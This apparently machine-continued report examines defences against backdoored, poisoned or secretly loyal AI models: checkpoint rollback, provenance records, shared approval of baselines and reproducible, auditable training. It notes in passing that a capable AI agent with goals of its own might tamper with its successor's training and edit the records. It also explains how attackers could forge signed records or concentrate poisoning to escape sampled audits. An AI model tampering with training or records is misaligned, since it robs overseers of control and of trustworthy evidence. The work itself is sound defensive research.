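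To check an old checkpoint by comparison, the developer needs a copy that is known to be clean, and a developer who had that copy could simply restore it. Comparing two suspect checkpoints won't reveal a backdoor that both contain.

The circularity is weaker in some cases. If a developer has published its weights, thousands of people may have downloaded them before the attack, and an intruder is unlikely to have reached all those copies. A developer that keeps its weights secret has no such copies, but it can compare neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run. If a few neurons change abruptly between the February and March checkpoints while everything else changes gradually, somebody may have edited the March one. The developer doesn't have to trust either checkpoint to notice this. But if the attacker edited the first checkpoint in the archive, all the later ones may have inherited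 the edit, and there will be no abrupt change to find.

Neither a valid signature nor a match with a trusted original rules out poisoned training data, and re-running the training on the same data wouldn't either.

### Auditing earlier checkpoints and keeping old ones

Dave Banerjee's post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, on his blog The Substrate, makes two proposals that don't depend on a trusted original. He suggests auditing earlier checkpoints of a suspect model, because a less capable version may be worse at hiding a loyalty. He also suggests keeping old checkpoints so that better auditors can examine them later.

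Earlier checkpoints should help most with a model that hides its loyalty by reasoning. Such a model has to recognise that it is being tested and work out what an innocent model would do. It might acquire the loyalty before it gets good at either, and auditors who test a series of checkpoints might catch it in between. But if an attacker plants the loyalty near the end of training, there is no such interval because the model already has both skills.

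Earlier checkpoints may be harder to audit for an ordinary backdoor. The backdoor goes unnoticed because its trigger is rare, and a less capable model doesn't encounter the trigger more often. For example, an auditor who tested only the pretrained versions of Hu and colleagues' models would probably have passed them.

Auditing earlier checkpoints is therefore better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If auditors find a loyalty in a checkpoint from April, they can look for its source in the training data used up to that point. If they find nothing in the March checkpoint, that checkpoint may be clean, or the loyalty may be present but not yet visible. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automated tests on every checkpoint as they make it, which would at least give investigators a series of results to compare. However, Banerjee and Aarne note that thorough audits of very large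 models take a lot of computing power.

Banerjee's other proposal, keeping old checkpoints for later, seems clearly worthwhile. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and storing it costs little compared with training. The developer has to guard the archive because each extra copy gives thieves another target, but it doesn't have to keep every checkpoint.

An archive also takes away one of the attacker's advantages. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that attackers may have a very strong advantage if they can practise against the defender's audits, and that companies might therefore restrict who knows the details. An attacker can't practise against tests invented after they plant a backdoor, and can't improve the backdoor in an archived copy as long as that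 copy stays out of reach. Microsoft's scanner, for example, could be run on any suitable checkpoint that a developer had kept from before 2026. A backdoor built on a sound cryptographic problem could still survive all future tests.

Better auditors may take years to arrive, so a developer whose model has just been compromised has to restore a checkpoint using the tests it already has. If the developer keeps a copy of that checkpoint, it may discover a few years later that the checkpoint had a backdoor. It will then have to track down everything the model has done since it was restored.

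## Which records must exist before an attack, and who should hold them?

A developer can find out what a bad checkpoint did or what it was trained on only if someone recorded this at the time. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that organisations often leave provenance until last, and that Google found it hard to add to existing training systems. The records also need to be kept by someone the attacker can't reach, which is hardest to arrange when the attacker runs the organisation.

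### What to write down

Each record is worth keeping because of a question that investigators may ask later:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Hash of every training document | Did the model train on this poisoned page? |
| Source and collection time of each document | Did the crawler copy the page before or after the attacker changed it? |
| Hashes and settings of the data filters | Did somebody weaken the filter that should have removed the poison? |
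| Versions of the training code, libraries and compilers | Which checkpoints passed through a tampered tool? |
| Random seeds | Can anyone repeat the run's random choices? |
| Batch order | At which step did the model first read the poison? |
| Optimiser state | Can training continue from this checkpoint as it did the first time? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Which versions are left from before that step? |
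| Approvals | Who accepted this change, and on what evidence? |
| Deployment history | Which machines ran the bad version, and when? |

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as a model's starting weights. A batch is the group of examples the model processes before the training program adjusts the weights. The optimiser state consists mainly of running averages that the program keeps for each weight and uses to calculate how much to adjust it.

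Batch order is probably the most useful of these records for working out when a model was poisoned. Suppose investigators find 250 poisoned documents in the data for a four-month training run. The batch order might show that the model read the first of them at step 41,200. The checkpoint from step 41,000 can't have been affected by those documents, though it could have been affected by others that investigators haven't found. Without the batch order, they would know only that the model read the 250 documents at some point in the four months.

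An attacker may tamper with the filters instead of trying to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could replace a filter with a less accurate one, or interfere with its development so that it never works well. They suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. Keeping dated results from these tests can also help the developer work out when an attack happened. For example, if the filter caught all 50 samples on 1 May but only 20 on 1 June, the developer should refilter everything that arrived in May.

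Recording which model wrote each synthetic training example helps investigators trace a compromised model's output. They would also need this record to know which examples to distrust if they read every one and saw nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. This transfer works only when both models derive from the same base model.

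Developers can't write all this down when a run begins. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that training often involves improvised steps that appear in no central configuration, and many training libraries let engineers feed in new data or code during a run. They describe three ways to record what happened. Developers can add logging to the programs that load data and save checkpoints, but other programs may read or write the same files. Storage systems can log every file access, but it is often hard to tell which dataset or model a file belonged to. The ideal is a sandbox, a closed environment that lets each job open only the files on a declared list and records everything the job reads and writes, but every team would have to agree to work this way.

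### How much space the records take

The fullest record that Banerjee and Aarne consider would cover every training step, including the weights before and after it, the optimiser state, the seeds and the batch. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A rough calculation supports them, using these assumptions:

- The model has 1.8 trillion weights and trains on 15 million documents containing 1.2 trillion tokens. These are the sample values in Sharif's draft standard.
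- A full checkpoint takes up 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages.
- Training takes 100,000 steps.
- Each token is about 4 bytes of text, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month.

| What the developer keeps | Size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| A full checkpoint at every step | 2.52 million terabytes | $50 million |
| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 2,520 terabytes | $50,000 |
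| The weights alone every 1,000 steps | 360 terabytes | $7,200 |
| The training text | 4.8 terabytes | $96 |
| A 32-byte hash of each document | 0.48 gigabytes | 1 cent |

Sharif's sample documents are very long, and a real collection of web pages might contain a thousand times as many. Even then, the hashes would cost only about $10 a month. A developer who can afford to train such a model can easily afford everything in the table except the first row. To recover the weights at step 41,200, the developer would have to repeat 200 steps from the saved checkpoint at step 41,000, which gives the same weights only if the training is reproducible.

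### What the main schemes cover

SLSA, the build-security project that analysed the TanStack attack, grades how well a build system protects its provenance. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
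| 3 | Builds can't affect one another or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

Chaudhuri and colleagues say the higher SLSA levels are particularly hard to reach for models, because training is long, uses a lot of resources and is hard to isolate. For example, an engineer who adds undeclared data halfway through a run breaks the level 3 rule that only declared inputs may affect a build. According to the SLSA specification, a product's level also doesn't indicate the level of its ingredients. This gap is serious for models because a perfectly isolated training run can still use a poisoned dataset.

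In-toto, an open-source framework, records a chain of steps carried out by different people. The *in-toto security self-assessment*, published by the open-source software foundation CNCF, explains that the project owner first signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of it. A user can check the records against the layout and notice, for instance, that somebody outside the data team filtered the data. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement gives an artifact's name and hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself, so a developer could use the format for datasets as well as programs.

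The in-toto framework was not designed to catch someone who follows every step but introduces a flaw by accident. A data team that unknowingly collects a poisoned web page would sign a correct record, and the chain would pass verification. An older version of the specification also assumes that no two developers collude and that the project owner has designed a sensible layout.

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries and the European Union published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. SecurityWeek lists its seven parts: metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and dataset properties. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it may become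 a reference for contracts and incident response. A company that learns that a dataset was poisoned could search its bills of materials for every model that used it. To find out when a model trained on the poisoned data, the company would also need provenance records of the training process, which a bill of materials isn't meant to provide.

Sharif's draft comes closest to covering a model's whole lifecycle. It describes signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and each output. Every record after the first contains the hash of the previous one, so a user can trace a single answer back to the training data. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and this version expired on 2 October 2026.

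The draft puts the document hashes into a tree like the one in a transparency log. A developer can then prove that a document was in the training data without revealing the others. But investigators usually want to know that a poisoned document was absent, and the draft provides no way to prove that. They would need the full list of hashes, and even then they would miss a copy with one changed comma. The sample records also omit information that would help with a rollback, including the seeds, batch order, optimiser state and version of the training code.

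### A chain with a broken link

Suppose a company keeps signed records for every step from collection to deployment. After an attack, its investigators check the records of the model in service (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Step | Input | Output | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages | Raw data 5d10… | Valid |
| Filtering | Raw data 5d10… | Filtered data 77c0… | Valid |
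| Training | Filtered data 77c0… | Weights a95e… | Valid |
| Quantisation | Weights c2b7… | Smaller copy 3f08… | Valid |
| Deployment | Smaller copy 3f08… | 400 servers | Valid |

All five signatures are valid, but the chain breaks at quantisation. The training run produced weights a95e, but somebody quantised weights c2b7, which no recorded step produced. An attacker may have swapped the weights, or an engineer may have fine-tuned the model and forgotten to record it. Either way, the company shouldn't trust the copy on its servers until it knows where c2b7 came from. The break doesn't cast doubt on a95e, so the company could quantise those weights again with clean tools.

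### How a record can be authentic and false

An attacker who controls the training system could close this gap by making the system sign another record, falsely stating that routine safety training turned a95e into c2b7. The signature would still be genuine. The attacker could also leave 250 poisoned documents off the signed list of training data. In Sharif's draft, the weights record refers to a dataset by its hash, but the signer could enter the hash of any dataset, so the record doesn't prove that the weights came from that data.

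An accurate record can also mislead. SLSA accepts that the attestations on the malicious TanStack packages were accurate, but they couldn't show that the workflow was running an attacker's code. According to SLSA, several reports described the packages as having valid level 3 attestations, although the build service didn't isolate builds as level 3 requires. Sharif's sample data record has a similar weakness. It shows that a screening program flagged no documents, but a disabled program would also have flagged none.

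One remedy is to have two systems record the same event. If the training system lists 15,000,000 documents and the storage system's log shows that 15,000,250 were read, investigators know something is wrong. To hide the discrepancy, an attacker would have to alter both records consistently. Google was exploring a similar approach in 2024, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. It wanted to draw provenance from its existing data-access logs so that it wouldn't have to rely on the AI platform alone.

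Hardware attestation also removes some of the need to rely on the training system's software for these records. A chip with a built-in key measures the program it loads and signs the result, so an attacker can't easily replace the training program and claim that the original is running. This shifts trust to the chip's maker. The signed result shows only which program started, and an approved program can still train on poisoned data. Sharif's draft has a field for this kind of evidence, but only in the deployment record, so it can't show how the model was trained.

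### Keeping the records out of reach

Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data, along with regular hash checks and copies in several places. Write-once storage protects an entry only after it is written, so an entry that was false when written stays false and is harder to remove. The developer should therefore send records to the store as events happen. If it copies them across once a week, an intruder has up to a week to edit them first.

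Many such stores are write-once only because of a setting, which an administrator may be able to change. The SLSA documentation describes a software example in which an administrator switches off a protection rule, pushes through a change, and switches the rule back on to hide it. It suggests setting the rule at a higher level, which that administrator can't control. For AI records, this means that the people who run the training system shouldn't also run the archive, and neither should AI agents that work on training. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a capable agent with goals of its own might tamper with the training of its successor. An agent that did so would also have a reason to edit the records.

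Separate administrators still work for the same organisation, and its leaders can order them to cooperate or shut down the archive. A copy held outside is harder to suppress, but it may expose the organisation's secrets. The weights are the most sensitive part, because anyone who steals them has the whole model. A list of document hashes carries a legal risk, because a publisher could hash its own books and look for them in the list. Sharif counts more than $4 billion in damages at stake in pending lawsuits over training data.

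The developer can avoid most of this exposure by depositing only the root of the hash tree, which is 32 bytes long and doesn't let outsiders test for particular documents. If the developer later produces its full records, the outside holder can check them against the root. But nobody can recover destroyed records from the root. It might make sense to give the root to several outside bodies and an encrypted copy of the full archive to one or two custodians, and keep the decryption key elsewhere.

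### Who decides which version is good?

Even with complete records, somebody has to judge the evidence and certify a checkpoint to restore, and whoever controls that decision can abuse it.

A chief executive who has secretly had a model trained to be loyal to him could use a rollback to preserve that loyalty. He could announce a break-in, perhaps one he staged, and order a return to an earlier checkpoint that is already loyal to him. If his staff hold the signing keys and training records and he chooses the auditors, outsiders would see a company recovering responsibly from an attack. The emergency would help him, because people expect some checks to be relaxed to save time. Once the company had certified this checkpoint, every later rollback would restore the loyalty.

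Banerjee and Aarne worry most about such executives when a company's AI suddenly becomes much more capable, since the temptation would then be greatest. They also consider junior researchers a risk, because they work directly on the training and attract less attention. The law may not deter either group much, since according to Banerjee and Aarne the main US computer-crime statute is untested against employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

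The software schemes aren't designed for a dishonest leader. SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that intend to produce malicious software. Its *Source integrity threats* treats approval by "two trusted persons" as a stand-in for the software producer's intent. This works when one employee acts against the organisation's wishes. But if the head of the organisation wants the tampering, two obedient subordinates can approve it, and their approval will correctly reflect the leader's intent.

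Political and military leaders may be harder to check than executives. A president or defence minister may be able to classify the records, decide who gets clearance to read them, and order officers to sign them. If a president had the security forces' models made loyal to him personally, he could have that version certified as the official baseline. Technicians who later found and removed the loyalty would then appear to be tampering with an approved model.

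A written statement of how the model should behave would help. Banerjee and Aarne want deployment logs to include one, along with the tests and the names of the approvers. If a legislature or a court held a copy from before the dispute, the technicians could show that the model was approved to follow lawful orders from the chain of command but did something else. The leader could still write a vague statement or order a new one, but he would have to do so where others could see it.

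### Sharing the decision

One safeguard is to require several approvers to certify a baseline. Suppose any three of five can do so, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent. But if three of them report to an executive who can direct their approvals and has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the risk rises to at least 10 per cent. The approvers should therefore come from bodies with different leaders and funders, such as the developer, an outside auditor, a public testing institute and a large customer. For a military model, they might include a legislative committee and a court.

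The approvers could still collude, and a leader who can offer promotions or threaten prosecutions may be able to arrange it. Honest approvers can also fail by approving changes without looking at them. SLSA doesn't cover this failure, which is a particular danger with models because nobody can read the weights. An approver who sees only a summary from the developer's own staff adds little protection. Each body needs enough access to check the hashes and run its own tests, but wider access increases the risk of leaks. The bodies could limit this risk by testing the model on the developer's premises, on machines that the developer doesn't control.

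Requiring approval can delay a rollback, which is a reasonable objection when a compromised model is running in hospitals or on a battlefield. The approvers could avoid much of this delay by certifying baselines in advance, perhaps at every major release. The operator could then install any certified version at once and would need new approval only for other versions. This also prevents a leader from using the confusion of an incident to install an uncertified version. Stopping a suspect model could require fewer approvals than installing a new one, except where a sudden stop would be dangerous. The approvers also need a way to meet at short notice so that they can quickly withdraw a certified version if new evidence casts doubt on it.

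Outside custodians keep copies that a leader can't quietly replace, but a government can order a custodian in its own country to surrender a copy or keep silent about it. Custodians in two countries would be harder to coerce, though few governments would send a military model's weights abroad. They might let a foreign custodian hold a hash of the weights instead. A government could still force its own custodian to hand over or destroy the weights, but it couldn't make different weights match a hash that others already held.

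Independent witnesses can guard the log of approvals in the same way as a log of signatures. A leader who certified a disloyal version in June couldn't later backdate the approval to January. But the witnesses see only hashes, so they can't tell whether an entry is true or stop him from adding a false one in June. A rival may also be able to infer from the timing of entries when a new model is ready. The developer can prevent this by adding an entry every day, whether or not anything has happened.

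Banerjee and Aarne suggest another protection that doesn't depend on certifying the right version. Governments could buy AI systems from several developers and use one company's model to check the work of another's. If an executive corrupted his own company's baseline, the other companies' models might still detect the results. This arrangement costs more and offers less protection against a head of government, who may be able to pressure all the suppliers at once.

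## Can re-running the training prove where a checkpoint came from?

An attacker who controls the training system can sign a false record of how a checkpoint was made. The developer could test the record by training again with the same data, code and settings. If the new weights matched the old ones bit for bit, the developer would know that the recorded process produces this checkpoint and that nobody edited the weights along the way. With ordinary tools, however, the weights will almost certainly differ even when the record is accurate.

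### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Every training step contains an enormous number of such sums.

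Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, a report from the AI company Gensyn, describe several things that change the order or the rounding:

- A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPU models combine the partial sums in different patterns.
- When many GPUs share the training, they also have to add their results together. The order depends on how many there are and how they communicate.
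- Data-loading programs usually divide the examples according to the number of GPUs, so a cluster of a different size puts different examples in each batch.
- Starting from the same seed, an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers.
- Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while the others keep them by default.

Compilers add to the problem by sometimes merging a multiplication and an addition into one operation. This merging also made it hard for Liu and Tsai to reproduce quantised models.

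These differences are tiny at first, but each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so they can grow over a long run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the pretraining of a model with 1 billion weights twice, with identical starting weights and the same data in the same order. They gave copies of the original and both reruns the same safety training. Then they measured how often each copy gave in to 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. Two models that gave in to the same prompts equally often would have a correlation of 1:

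| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same seed and data, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

A rerun from the same seed resembled the original only slightly more than a run from a new seed did. The two reruns used the same hardware and software as each other, yet their correlation was only 0.851.

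A developer that lost its clean checkpoints and retrained from complete records could therefore get a model with different weaknesses, and would have to repeat the safety tests. It also couldn't tell whether somebody had edited an old checkpoint by comparing it with the new model, because the two would differ everywhere even without an edit.

### Repeatable on one machine or on any machine

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, two properties that people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, while a bitwise reproducible one also gives the same result on different hardware. PyTorch, a common framework for training models, has settings that help make training deterministic. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), PyTorch's guidance is that training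 can be made repeatable on a given platform and release, but that ordinary processors and GPUs are generally not guaranteed to give exactly the same results.

Determinism may be enough for a developer that keeps a second set of identical machines for audits. But after a few years the developer may no longer have those machines, and outside auditors may never have had them. Repeating a run on the original cluster is also a weak test if the attacker altered that cluster, because the alteration may affect the second run in the same way.

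Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes results reproducible by fixing details of the computation that normally vary with the hardware. It always adds numbers in the same order and never merges a multiplication with an addition. On all hardware, it treats numbers near zero the way Apple's chips do, because those chips are the least flexible. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result is the same whichever lane computes it. The data loader similarly defines one fixed sequence of text, and the size of the cluster affects only which GPU reads which part.

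### Open-1B

Gensyn used these tools to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Gensyn released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and hashes for every step. The hashes cover the batch, weights, optimiser state and gradients (the calculated directions for adjusting the weights).

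An auditor can replay a step on one ordinary computer:

1. The auditor's program loads the weights and optimiser state from before the step.
2. It works through the batches that the 48 GPUs handled in parallel, one after another.
3. It adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.
4. It adjusts the weights, computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

The six machines in the cluster added their results in pairs, then added those sums together, and so on. A single computer that added the results from first to last would round differently, so the audit program follows the cluster's pairing. The program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and the main types of ordinary processor.

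Judging by the cluster's measured speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, and a home computer much longer. Since Gensyn kept a checkpoint only every 100 steps, an auditor checking step 41,237 presumably has to replay forward from step 41,200.

The training run provided some evidence that the method works. Gensyn had to restart the run several times from an earlier checkpoint, and each time compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the restart. This tested whether the run was repeatable on Gensyn's own cluster. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors cover the whole run between them, but they do not report completing such an audit.

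The method makes training much slower. On six machines, an optimised PyTorch version of the same training ran 5.2 times as fast without counting the method's hashing, and about 6.7 times as fast with hashing included. Hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. The gap might be larger for a company with a better network, because the slow connection between Gensyn's machines held PyTorch back more than it did RepOps. On a single machine, where the network doesn't matter, PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast even without counting hashing. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all the added hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

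The model's quality suffered too. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Most of this gap may be because OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens. But Gensyn also trained Open-1B with 8-bit arithmetic to recover some of the lost speed, which made Open-1B's predictions measurably worse than those of a 16-bit PyTorch model trained on the same data.

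Open-1B is an important demonstration, but its audit covers only pretraining, so it couldn't detect a backdoor added in later fine-tuning. The report also describes RepOps, the library that all the audits rely on, as proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to check. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the idea. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network, with its own digital token, that sells AI judgements which anyone can re-run and confirm.

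Fine-tuning is shorter than pretraining, so it should take less computation to audit. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced fine-tuning, replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. The reproducible arithmetic changed the models' accuracy at predicting the next token by at most 0.011 percentage points. The runs were only 300 steps long, but many real fine-tuning jobs are short too. A developer who can't accept a fivefold slowdown in pretraining could start by making its fine-tuning replayable.

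### How many steps must an auditor check?

Replaying every step costs roughly as much as the original training, so auditors may want to check a random sample. Suppose an attacker falsified m steps, for example by training on documents that don't appear in the record, and the auditors check a random fraction f of all steps. Each false step has a chance of 1 − f of escaping. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about:

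1 − (1 − f)^m

If auditors check 10 per cent of the steps, they have a 10 per cent chance of catching a single false step. If there are a hundred false steps, they have a more than 99.99 per cent chance of catching at least one. Checking only 1 per cent of the steps lowers that chance to 63 per cent.

Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who has to interfere many times, but poisoning may not require this. Open-1B's training documents averaged 1,356 tokens, and a typical step covered 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit easily into one step. The auditors' chances depend on how the attacker spreads them out:

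| Hidden documents per step | False steps | Chance of detection if auditors check 1% | Chance if they check 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 25 | 22% | 93% |
| 1 | 250 | 92% | Over 99.99% |

An attacker probably could not plant a lasting backdoor through a single training step. Training programs limit how far one step can move the weights, and Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random through the training data. But an attacker who can write to the weights could edit them directly between two steps and record the result as the product of ordinary training. Only one step would then fail a replay, so auditors would have to replay 95 per cent of the run to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the attacker.

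The formula also assumes that auditors pick individual steps. If they have to start from saved checkpoints, it is more efficient to replay whole intervals, but this helps an attacker who concentrates the damage. Suppose all hundred false steps lie between two neighbouring Open-1B checkpoints. Auditors who replay a random tenth of the intervals have only a 10 per cent chance of choosing that one, although they replay as many steps as before. Saving checkpoints more often reduces this problem. One test in ReplayAudit used intervals of only five steps.

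Volunteers who choose steps at random will also check some of the same steps. After 80,957 such checks of Open-1B, about 37 per cent of its steps would still be unchecked, and it would take around 960,000 checks before every step had probably been checked. A coordinator could avoid most of this waste by assigning the steps. However the auditors divide the work, the developer must publish or deposit its hashes before it learns which steps they will check. Otherwise a dishonest developer could make sure those steps were clean.

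Investigators who know roughly when a break-in occurred can replay every step from that period instead of a sample. If an intruder had access to the cluster between steps 50,000 and 52,000, replaying all 2,000 steps for Open-1B would take about 500 hours on one H100, or half a day on 48. The investigators need a trustworthy checkpoint from step 50,000 and hashes that the intruder couldn't change.

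A developer could also shorten the dwell time by replaying steps while training continues. Suppose a separate team with clean software replays a random 1 per cent of steps. If an intruder altered the training code so that every step came out slightly wrong, the team would catch this after about 100 steps on average. At Open-1B's speed, that is under an hour of training, plus the time for the replay. The same audit would probably miss a single edit to the weights.

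### Cheaper checks and stronger proofs

Several other methods try to avoid the slowdown, or spare the checker from repeating the work.

Hengrui Jia and others proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves regular checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A checker then re-runs some of the steps and accepts any result close to the recorded one, so ordinary hardware is good enough. Researchers later showed that an attacker could exploit this tolerance by starting from finished weights and building a false history whose steps would all be accepted. Congyu Fang and others, including some of the original inventors, described further attacks in 2023. For example, the checker was supposed to re-run the steps that changed the weights most, so an attacker could falsify the smaller steps and include a few large, genuine ones for the checker to find.

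Proof-of-training-data, from Dami Choi and others, relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. If the record lists a batch of documents shortly before a checkpoint, the checker looks for this improvement on those documents. The method can reveal that a developer left out or replaced a large part of the declared data, but a few hundred extra documents are much harder to notice. Donaghy and colleagues make this objection to both methods. It is a strong objection because a poisoning attack may need only a small addition.

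Optimistic verification, which Megha Srivastava and others published in 2024, aims for an exact match. The trainer computes each result with extra precision and then rounds it. Two machines usually get the same rounded number, but the results may differ when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers. If one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3. The trainer records which way it rounded the close cases, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The method is "optimistic" because users accept the result unless an auditor challenges it.

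In refereed re-execution, at least two parties run the same training and a referee settles any disagreement. Gensyn's *Verde* describes such a system, for which the company created RepOps. Suppose two parties report different final hashes for a run of 80,957 steps. The referee first compares their hashes halfway through. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. The referee keeps halving the interval and finds the first step on which they disagree after about 17 comparisons. The referee then finds the first operation within that step that differs, and runs only that operation to see who is right. The result can be trusted if at least one party is honest. The method is useful for buying computing power from strangers, but a developer would have to pay for the whole run at least twice.

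The strongest method is a zero-knowledge proof, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it carried out the computation correctly. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the data or the weights. This would suit a secret military model, whose owner can't hand its checkpoints to volunteers. But making the proof is slow. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and others needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, one machine would take more than two years to prove as many steps as Open-1B had, and Open-1B is 160 times as large as that classifier.

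In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim much faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds a step. Their method trains only a small add-on to a language model and replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove. The paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, and its figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

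The methods have reached very different scales:

| Method | What the checker does | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Repeats some steps and accepts a near match | About 25 million weights, in the original tests |
| Proof-of-training-data | Looks for signs that the model has just read the declared data | About 1 billion, in the original tests |
| Optimistic verification | Repeats the training with the recorded rounding | 117 million |
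| Refereed re-execution | Settles the first disagreement between two runs | 1.61 billion (Open-1B, which uses Verde's library but not its referee) |
| Exact replay of fine-tuning | Repeats steps and requires a perfect match | 14 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Checks a mathematical proof | 10 million |

Proofs about a model's answers have advanced further than proofs about its training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Producing a reply with its proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing the reply alone.

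FlashProve can't show how the weights came about, but it could help customers check which weights are in use after a rollback. Its user first receives a short commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash does. The operator could publish a commitment to the restored weights, and customers could occasionally ask for a proof that their replies came from those weights. With the reported overhead, this is feasible for spot checks but not for every reply.

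### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

Pretraining uses text that exists before the run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data during the run. It writes answers, another program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If one word differs early in a replay, the rest of that answer may change, along with its score, the weight adjustment and every later answer.

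An auditor could avoid this by accepting the recorded answers and replaying only the adjustments. But then an attacker could add answers the model never wrote, including some that contain a trigger and a malicious command, and the replay would still match. To rule this out, the auditor must be able to make the model write the same answers again, which requires inference, the process of generating answers, to be reproducible too.

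Re-running the same computation usually doesn't give exactly the same result. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B maths problems under 12 configurations, with different numbers of GPUs and different batch sizes. Even with a fixed random seed, the model wrote 12 different answers to every problem in one set. An earlier fix that deals only with batch size reduced this to about eight.

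Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to adjust the weights, and split the model across a different number of GPUs in each. The two programs then compute slightly different probabilities for the same words, even with the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues fix the order of addition with a tree. Suppose a calculation produces eight partial sums. A single GPU adds the first to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on, then keeps adding the results in pairs until one total remains. If two GPUs share the work, each adds up half of the tree, and they combine the two totals at the end. The additions are the same in both cases, so the rounding is too. With this method and the batch-size fix, all four models they tested, the largest with 32 billion weights, gave identical answers in every configuration. They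 claim agreement across GPU numbers and batch sizes, but not between different kinds of GPU; they tested two kinds separately.

The method made Qwen3-8B take 22 to 63 per cent longer to answer. This is far less than the slowdown in Open-1B's training, and developers may have a reason to accept it even if they don't care about audits. In a test on school maths problems with a model of 1.7 billion weights, exact agreement between the two programs raised the final score from 60 to 73 per cent. This was only one experiment, but if larger models benefit similarly, developers may adopt reproducible inference to improve their models, and auditors would only need to persuade them to keep the hashes.

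Some reinforcement learning can't be repeated. If an agent searched the web during training, the pages may have changed by the time of the re-run, and people may rate the same answer differently the second time. The developer has to record these inputs, and the auditor has to rely on that record.

### What a perfect match leaves open

A replay shows that the declared data and code lead to the declared weights. If an attacker posted 250 poisoned pages on the web and a crawler collected them, those pages are part of the declared data, so the model will learn the same backdoor in the replay and every hash will match. ReplayAudit includes such a case as a negative control, which a replay is not supposed to detect.

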